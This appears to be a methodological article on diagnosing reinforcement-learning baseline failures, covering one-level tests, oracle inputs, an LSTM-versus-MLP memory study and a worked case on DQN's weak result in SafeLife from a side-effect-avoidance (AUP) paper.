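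Recording how each failed episode ended also helps. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train agents to steer a simulated wheeled robot through layouts from four generators. An agent trained only on open spaces with scattered obstacles solved 3.3% of mazes and crashed in the other 96.7%. An agent trained on all four kinds of layout solved 76.7%, crashed in 4.2% and ran out of time in 19.1%. The first agent had never learned to drive around walls, while the second had but still got lost or stuck, which suggests testing memory or planning next.

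### From one level to many

If the baseline fails certain levels, the experimenter can train a new agent on just one of them. Success shows that the level has a solution, that the agent can find the reward and that its network can represent a working policy. It also suggests that the baseline failed because the levels vary. In MiniGrid, for example, IMPALA solved a fixed maze but failed when the maze changed.

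However, an agent that passes the one-level test may have only memorised a route rather than learned the task in general. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a PPO agent trained on a single level for 30 million steps performed well on that level, but its scores on unseen levels stayed low and did not noticeably improve with further training.

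Failing the test isn't conclusive either. Justesen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which DQN and A2C learned nothing from one level of Frogs in 1 million steps. But A2C did learn the game when its training started with easy levels. A hard level on its own may not give an agent any early success to learn from.

Training on one level, then 10, 100 and more shows where learning starts to fail, but the agent also gets less practice on each level unless the runs get longer. Suppose the agent needs 200,000 steps to learn a typical level alone. Tests with 100 levels should then include a run of at least 20 million steps, which gives the agent the same amount of practice per level. If it still fails, too little practice is no longer a good explanation, and the experimenter can look at noisy gradients or value mismatch.

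If the baseline's saved learning curve was still improving when training stopped, the natural next test is a longer run. If the curve was flat, more steps with the same settings may be wasted, and it makes more sense to try smaller policy changes or more data per update, which Beukman and colleagues used as remedies for stalled PPO agents.

### Supplying missing information

An agent can fail because its observations lack information it needs. To test for this, the experimenter can add the information and train again. Patterson and colleagues call an agent given such information an oracle baseline, and use it to show what score is attainable with that information.

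Jestel and colleagues gave their robot directions to the next five points on a route calculated by A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. PPO solved 70.3% of mazes with neither directions nor memory in the network, 81.0% with memory alone, and 98.8% with directions alone. All these agents earned reward for progress along the planned route, so the 28.5-point gain from directions came from observing the route. The gain from memory is less certain, because the agents with memory also trained with half as many workers and with rollouts four times as long.

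A* finds the route, so the result shows that PPO can learn to drive through mazes along a given route, but not that it can learn to find one. A simple controller with no learning followed the same route and solved 96.8% of mazes at 1 metre per second, but only 0.8% at 2 metres per second. The PPO agents could drive at up to 3 metres per second and had learned to slow down for tight corners.

A small hint isolates a cause better than a nearly complete solution does. For example, giving the critic a level index tests for value mismatch without giving the policy any information about the level. The experimenter should also give the same information to the new method. If both algorithms improve by 20 points, the information matters for the task but doesn't explain the gap between them.

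### A solid gap with the wrong explanation

In the XLand-MiniGrid study, the LSTM outperformed the MLP, a small network without memory. The obvious explanation was memory, because the ball is often out of the agent's view. Running more seeds would have measured the gap more precisely but would not have tested that explanation.

The LSTM had two other advantages. It had about four times as many trainable weights, and it could keep track of how many steps had passed. Time matters in this task because the reward for picking up the ball falls from almost 1 at the start to about 0.1 at the 32-step limit.

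In the second part of the study, Reveron-Fonseca trained the networks again, with versions that separated these advantages, on new seeds and for 300,000 steps instead of 200,000. A "clock" is one extra input that gives the current time step. In the final test, each agent played each of 64 sealed levels four times. No agent had seen these levels, and Reveron-Fonseca fixed the main analysis before opening them.

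| Network | Seeds | Success on sealed levels | When added |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 20 | 95.0% | Planned |
| Wide MLP with clock | 20 | 91.7% | Planned |
| LSTM with its memory erased at every step | 20 | 67.0% | Planned |
| MLP with the last four views and clock | 10 | 74.2% | Planned |
| Small MLP | 10 | 61.9% | Planned |
| Wide MLP without clock | 10 | 65.1% | After an interim look |
| LSTM with erased memory and clock | 10 | 91.5% | After the main result |
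| Small MLP with clock | 10 | 90.7% | After the main result |

The wide MLP has about as many weights as the LSTM but no memory. Under the written plan, the LSTM had to beat the wide MLP with a clock by at least 15 points before the difference could be attributed to the LSTM's memory. The LSTM led by 3.3 points (95% interval 0.9 to 6.0).

Erasing the LSTM's memory at every step lowered its performance by 28 points, so the network depends on that memory. But giving the memoryless version a clock restored 24 of those points, so the LSTM seems to use its memory mainly to keep time.

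On the ten seeds that all the networks shared, the LSTM led the small MLP by 34 points. Widening the MLP closed 9% of that gap and then adding the clock closed another 78%, leaving 13%. The clock accounts for most of the gap in either order, since adding it first closed 84% and then widening the network closed another 3%.

These shares are exploratory. Reveron-Fonseca added the wide MLP without a clock after looking at 46 of the first 80 runs, and the last two networks in the table after seeing the main result. The effect of width alone is also uncertain, with an interval from −0.4 to 5.8 points. The comparison that produced the 3.3-point lead was planned from the start, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the later additions.

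The gap probably has a cause similar to value mismatch. A critic that can't track the time step has to give the same value to the same view at step 2 and at step 30, although much less reward is available at step 30. Its prediction averages over time steps, much as a shared critic's averages over levels. The LSTM can avoid this by counting steps. A linear formula could predict the time step from the trained LSTM's memory with an R² of 0.84 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.52 before training. Reveron-Fonseca didn't run a version of the task whose reward is independent of time, which would have tested this explanation directly.

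Extra inputs can make learning harder. The network with four views and a clock received the same inputs as the wide MLP with a clock, plus the three previous views, and scored 17.5 points lower. An agent that doesn't improve in the information test may therefore still have needed the information it was given.

The study covers only this small task, one algorithm and small networks. In a task where the agent has to remember something it saw earlier, memory could easily add far more than 3 points. The remaining lead could also come from remembering the scene or from tracking time in a more useful way than the added input allows.

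Researchers have also underestimated standard methods on a larger scale. In earlier work, model-free algorithms with memory usually did worse than specialised algorithms on tasks with hidden information. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, chose the network design and settings of such an algorithm more carefully. Their version learned faster and reached higher final scores than the specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments.

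### When a claim of algorithmic failure is justified

Patterson and colleagues point out that a paper presenting a new method as the fix for an older method's failure makes two claims. Researchers can show that the new method works by finding one group of settings that succeeds, but showing that the older method fails is much harder because they have to rule out that other settings would have made it work. In an example on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, DQN looked much worse than a supposedly new algorithm when run with settings tuned for another environment, but DQN improved greatly after retuning.

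No experiment can try every setting, but a claim of algorithmic failure is reasonable when these conditions hold:

- The gap is larger than the uncertainty from training seeds, and from test levels if the claim covers new ones.
- Some agent, planner or person has solved the kinds of levels that the baseline fails.
- The same code gets good results on a task where the algorithm is known to work.
- The baseline stays below the required score in longer runs, with settings tuned for the longer budget and enough data per update.
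- The gap remains when both algorithms have matched workers and equal tuning effort.
- Both algorithms have the same information, and plausible missing inputs don't close the gap.

The claim should also be specific about what failed. These tests can support the claim that PPO without memory stayed below 45% for 100 million steps under all 20 settings tried, but not the far broader claim that model-free learning can't solve mazes.

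Sometimes a short argument can replace much of this testing. Suppose a sign at the start of a corridor shows whether the cheese is to the left or the right of a junction at the far end. Both cases are equally common, the junction looks the same in both, and the agent gets only one choice. A policy that responds only to the current view can't succeed more than half the time, however long it trains. The limit comes from the policy's lack of memory, not from PPO, which can also train a network with memory.

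### Capability and ease of use

An algorithm that needs longer training, more workers, careful tuning and an extra input is harder to use, but that doesn't show what it is capable of learning. Most users will never run seven tests to get it working, so the objection that it has already failed in practice is fair as a criticism of its ease of use.

For example, suppose an experimenter tries 20 combinations of settings on the baseline. Two reach 60% and the rest reach 40%. If those two still reach 60% on new seeds, the baseline can match the new method. But someone who picks one of the 20 at random can expect only 42%. If the new method scores at least 55% with almost any settings, it is much easier to use, and the experimenter can report that without claiming that the baseline can't learn the task.

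*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) argues that the usual practice of tuning first and reporting the best settings ignores this difference. Its extreme example is an algorithm that treats every weight of its policy as a setting to tune. Once the tuning had found the best policy, the algorithm would look perfect, although it had learned nothing itself.

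Their alternative is to evaluate "complete" algorithms, which need no settings from the user. An existing algorithm becomes complete if, for instance, each run draws its settings at random from a stated distribution. Bad draws lower the average score, so the score reflects how hard the algorithm is to set up. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead measures how much an algorithm's best performance depends on tuning it separately for each environment. The number of settings has grown from 16 in DQN to 25 in Rainbow.

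The kind of help the agent gets also matters. A clock is easy to add and available wherever the agent runs, so it is reasonable to include one in the baseline from the start. An agent that depends on a planned route, however, can't be used where no map exists.

The baseline's best reproducible score is the relevant result for a researcher who wants to know whether model-free learning can handle changing levels. The 42% matters more to an engineer who can't easily test different settings on the real system. Patterson and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that controls a data centre's cooling, where trying even a handful of settings may be unrealistic.

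## A worked case: PPO and DQN in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested a way to keep agents from damaging their surroundings. They compared it with several alternatives, including DQN, which did extremely poorly on one of four tasks. Few people would choose plain DQN for such a task now, but the paper gives enough detail to work through what could have caused the low score.

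### SafeLife and its two scores

The experiment used SafeLife, a family of generated grid worlds based on Conway's Game of Life (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019, *SafeLife 1.0*). In the Game of Life, every cell of a grid is alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a live cell dies unless it has two or three living neighbours. In SafeLife, an agent walks around this grid and can add or remove live cells next to it. It must either build patterns on blue squares or remove red cells, then leave through an exit. It loses the points it earned for any work that comes undone.

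Most levels also contain green cells, which don't affect the agent's reward. Green patterns are often fragile, and an agent that takes the shortest route through one may destroy it. SafeLife therefore gives a separate score for side effects, which the agent never sees. This score compares where the green cells end up with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. In Wainwright and Eckersley's version, a cell that ends up one square away adds about 0.2 to the score, and a cell that disappears adds 1. In a level where nothing moves by itself, an agent can get a perfect score of zero by standing still, so the side-effect score means little without the reward.

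The generator makes stable patterns by trial and error. It picks a cell that would change at the next step, alters one of its neighbours to reduce the instability, and repeats this until nothing would change. Some levels also contain spawners, which create live yellow cells at random, so the same actions in those levels can lead to different results.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues were testing attainable utility preservation (AUP). The method penalises an action that changes how well the agent could pursue some other goal, even a meaningless one. Destroying a green pattern tends to close off options for many goals, so one arbitrary goal may be enough to detect the damage. With a single auxiliary goal, the agent's reward becomes

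R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ |Q_aux(s, a) − Q_aux(s, ∅)|,

where R is the ordinary reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and Q_aux is the predicted return on the auxiliary goal. Suppose the agent could expect 5.0 on that goal after waiting and 4.2 after knocking out a green cell. With λ = 0.1, knocking out the cell costs 0.08 points. A step the agent can easily take back costs much less. Because of the absolute value, the agent also pays for actions that make the auxiliary goal easier.

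To create an auxiliary reward, the experimenters let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress each picture of the game into one number, which they used as the reward. The agent then spent 1 million steps learning Q_aux. It started on the real task only after these 1.1 million steps, with λ rising gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

AUP changes the reward but not the learning algorithm. The AUP agent and the PPO agent both learn with PPO, so comparing them isolates the effect of the penalty fairly well. DQN differs from PPO in its learning rule, its use of a replay memory and its way of exploring.

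### Four tasks and 18 runs

| Task | What the agent has to do | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| prune-still-easy | Remove red cells | 5 million |
| append-still-easy | Build patterns on blue squares | 5 million |
| append-still | The same, with more green cells | 6 million |
| append-spawn | Build patterns while spawners add yellow cells | 2 million on append-still-easy, then 3 million on append-spawn |

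AUP's preparation counted towards these totals. On append-still, all agents got an extra million steps so that they could converge.

For each task, the experimenters generated four sets of eight levels. Each agent was trained and scored on the same eight levels. PPO trained with five seeds on each of three sets and three seeds on the fourth, for 18 runs per task. DQN did not train on the fourth set, so it had 15 runs per task.

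Of the two other agents, one received a penalty for any difference from the starting state, and the other was a version of AUP with a cruder auxiliary goal.

### DQN failed on one task

On append-still-easy, DQN learned more slowly than the others but eventually earned more reward than AUP. It also finished ahead of AUP on append-still and roughly matched it on prune-still-easy. The prune-still-easy result is weak evidence of skill, because Wainwright and Eckersley found that random moves can complete removal tasks given enough time.

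On append-spawn, DQN did extremely poorly. AUP earned 111% of PPO's reward there, with 39% of its side effects.

In an earlier version of the paper, with three trials per condition and no DQN, AUP earned 131% of PPO's reward and had 46% of its side effects on append-spawn. AUP also matched PPO's reward on append-still, but it fell behind there in the final version. Other details may have changed between the versions, so chance may not explain all of these differences, but the first three trials evidently didn't settle the sizes of the effects.

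### What could explain the DQN result

The missing penalty can't explain DQN's poor performance on append-spawn, because PPO also trained without it and learned the task far better. The cause must be a difference between PPO and DQN as the experimenters set them up.

Noise is unlikely to explain such a large shortfall. Having 15 runs instead of 18 raises the standard error by only about 10% if the runs are independent. The missing level set matters more, because DQN's average covers three sets and the other algorithms' averages cover four. If the fourth set was easy, it raised every average except DQN's. Comparing the algorithms on only the three shared sets would easily remove this problem.

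The training schedule seems a more likely explanation. Agents trained for 2 million steps on the easy task and then for 3 million steps with spawners. DQN learned slowly on append-still-easy, so it may have encountered spawners before it could reliably build a pattern. AUP had even fewer steps on append-spawn, 1.9 million after its preparation, but DQN may have needed more as a slower learner.

DQN's short exploration phase may have made this worse. The paper lists 4,000 exploration steps for DQN but doesn't make clear whether the rate of random moves falls over that period or the agent moves at random to fill its memory. The 4,000 steps are 0.08% of the budget, or about four full-length episodes. Unless the schedule restarted when the task changed, this phase ended almost 2 million steps before the agent saw a spawner. PPO's policy, by contrast, stays partly random throughout training.

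The replay memory was also small, holding 10,000 steps compared with the million frames in Mnih and colleagues' original DQN. SafeLife episodes can last about 1,000 steps, so if a single copy of the game filled the memory with long episodes, it would hold only ten. Ten episodes drawn at random from eight levels would cover about six different levels on average. DQN drew 64 stored transitions after every 16 steps, so it used each one only about four times before discarding it. Rare events involving a spawner would soon have dropped out of the memory.

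Turner and colleagues don't state how many workers each algorithm used, so we don't know whether the numbers were equal. In *start-training.py*, the training script in SafeLife's public code, PPO and DQN receive the same list of training environments, which would make it easy to give both the same number of workers. But that script isn't the study's own code, and it doesn't show how many environments are on the list.

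Tuning probably favoured PPO. The experimenters searched for good settings on append-still-easy and used them unchanged on the other three tasks, seemingly before they added DQN to the study. NeurIPS's published reviews of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) show that a reviewer asked for another learning algorithm besides PPO, and DQN appeared in the revision. All the agents shared a learning rate and a discount factor of 0.97, so there was no discount mismatch like the one between PPO and Rainbow on Procgen. Shared settings can still suit one algorithm better, and Wainwright and Eckersley had picked 0.97 while training PPO. They warned that performance was sensitive to it.

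Finally, DQN itself may be weak on tasks with spawners. Its targets use the highest predicted action value, which tends to be an overestimate when predictions are noisy, and spawners make returns noisier. This would explain why DQN failed on append-spawn but did decently on the three tasks without spawners. The schedule and the small memory would also explain it, since append-spawn was also the only task with a switch halfway.

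Computing time doesn't explain the result. A DQN run took 16 GPU-hours, a PPO run 6 and an AUP run 8.

### From eight levels to unlimited levels

The main experiment used only eight levels at a time. In a separate sweep on append-still-easy, Turner and colleagues trained AUP and PPO on 8, 16, 32 or unlimited levels, with "unlimited" meaning a new level every episode. They didn't include DQN in this sweep, so the study has no results for DQN on levels that change every episode.

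Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. For each number of levels, even AUP's worst configuration caused fewer side effects than PPO. With unlimited levels, one AUP configuration reduced side effects substantially without losing reward, although it needed more than one number to summarise the game picture.

The earlier version of the paper attributed the decline to PPO's trouble with generalising. One NeurIPS reviewer doubted this because PPO's own results hadn't got significantly worse. Another possible cause is AUP's encoder, which by default has to describe every level with a single number, a task that is harder with unlimited levels than with eight.

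Adding levels also reduced the practice on each one. With 5 million steps, PPO gets 625,000 steps on each of 8 levels, about 156,000 on each of 32, and at most about 1,000 on each when levels are unlimited. The sweep therefore can't separate the effect of more variety from the effect of less practice. Doing so would require longer runs on the larger sets.

The unlimited setting is also the only part of the study that shows how agents perform on unseen levels, because every episode uses a level the agent hasn't trained on. The agents trained on eight levels could have memorised them.

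Turner and colleagues remark that AUP's performance seemed sensitive to which set of levels the generator drew. The seeds for the 18 runs are nested within four sets, so the sample size for a claim about new sets is closer to four than to 18. Even if AUP had beaten PPO on all four sets, a sign-flip test on the four differences couldn't give a p-value below 2/16, or 0.125.

### Six times as many steps

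Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021), in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, ran something close to the missing control. They trained the DQN and PPO implementations that come with SafeLife on append-still for 5, 10 and 30 million steps, with levels from 13 difficulty settings. Each agent then played 1,000 episodes per setting. An agent passed a level if it filled enough blue squares and reached the exit within 1,000 steps. Reward is a share of the maximum, and the side-effect score is relative to the number of green cells:

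| Agent | Levels passed | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 9.7% | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| DQN, 5 million steps | 4.3% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| DQN, 10 million | 9.8% | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| DQN, 30 million | 29.9% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| PPO, 5 million | 68.2% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| PPO, 10 million | 67.8% | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| PPO, 30 million | 70.9% | 0.70 | 0.24 |

After 5 million steps, DQN passed fewer levels than random moves did. Most of the passes from random moves probably came from the easiest setting, a small board with no blue squares to fill, which makes up a thirteenth of the test. Even if all of DQN's passes came from those boards, it failed 44% of them. But DQN got more reward than random moves did, so it had learned something about building patterns.

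DQN's pass rate matched that of random play after 10 million steps and reached 30% after 30 million. PPO barely changed after 5 million steps. The gap in pass rate narrowed from 64 points to 41, so 5 million steps was clearly too short a budget for this DQN. The short budget may not have been the only problem, since DQN's pass rate after 30 million steps was still less than half of PPO's after 5 million.

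These figures seem to describe single trained agents. The standard deviations that Burden and colleagues report for the pass rates are exactly those of individual pass-or-fail episodes. For example, DQN's pass rate of 4.3% after 5 million steps has a standard deviation of 20.3 points, which is √(0.043 × 0.957). The standard deviations therefore don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. A jump in pass rate from 4% to 30% is hard to attribute to the random seed, but PPO's drop in side effects from 0.32 to 0.24 could be due to it.

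DQN had a low side-effect score after 5 million steps, but it also accomplished little and covered less of the board than any other agent in the study. An agent that hardly goes anywhere disturbs few cells, so DQN's low score doesn't show that it learned to avoid side effects.

In the 2020 study, DQN ended up with more reward than AUP in 5 million steps on eight easy levels. In the later study, which used a wide range of levels, it passed fewer levels than random play. This could mean that changing levels hurts DQN badly, but the later study's levels were also harder on the whole, which could explain the difference equally well. *How Sure to Be Safe?*, another later study that used SafeLife, found that task difficulty also influences the size of side effects.

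None of this later work repeats the 2020 design. *Homepage Demo*, a short Weights & Biases write-up of SafeLife runs, reports that the results were "all worse" with DQN in place of PPO, but these were quick tests. *Auxiliary Utility Preservation*, a public code repository, applies AUP to Procgen games, which is a different test of the method.

### Which runs would settle it

For DQN, the 2020 data show only that it did far worse than PPO with these settings and this schedule on a few small sets of append-spawn levels. The data are also fair evidence that AUP's penalty reduces side effects in SafeLife, since AUP and PPO use the same learning algorithm and played the same levels.

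These results don't show that DQN can't learn append-spawn. They also aren't evidence against model-free learning in general, since PPO and the AUP agent are both model-free. And they don't show how any agent trained on eight levels would do on a ninth.

The experimenters extended AUP's training from 5 million to 15 million steps, using three seeds. AUP's side effects fell on three tasks and rose by 17% on append-spawn. A longer run would have been a more useful control for DQN, which learned more slowly.

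At 16 GPU-hours per DQN run of 5 million steps, on the hardware of 2020, the most useful additions would have cost roughly this much for append-spawn:

| Added DQN runs | What they would test | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 runs on the fourth level set | Whether that set raised the other averages | 48 |
| 15 runs that restart exploration when the spawners appear | Whether DQN had stopped exploring too early | 240 |
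| 15 runs with a memory of 1 million steps | Whether the small memory lost rare events | 240 |
| 15 runs of 10 million steps | Whether the budget was too short | 480 |

If the saved DQN agents still exist, the first step should be to retest them alongside a random policy. This would take little time and would show whether "extremely poorly" means slightly above chance or below it. The wording alone is unreliable, because the paper gives contradictory accounts of how the cruder version of AUP performed on append-spawn.

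If restarting exploration brought DQN close to PPO, the other runs would hardly be needed. If none of the changes helped, the next possible causes to examine would be the number of workers and DQN's tendency to overestimate action values. Runs with double Q-learning could test for the overestimation. Training DQN on AUP's reward would instead test whether the penalty works with a learning algorithm other than PPO.

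More seeds on the same four sets would add little support for a claim about generated levels in general. Training one DQN agent and one PPO agent on each of twenty new sets would take about 440 GPU-hours. Testing every agent on levels outside its own set would add very little to that total.
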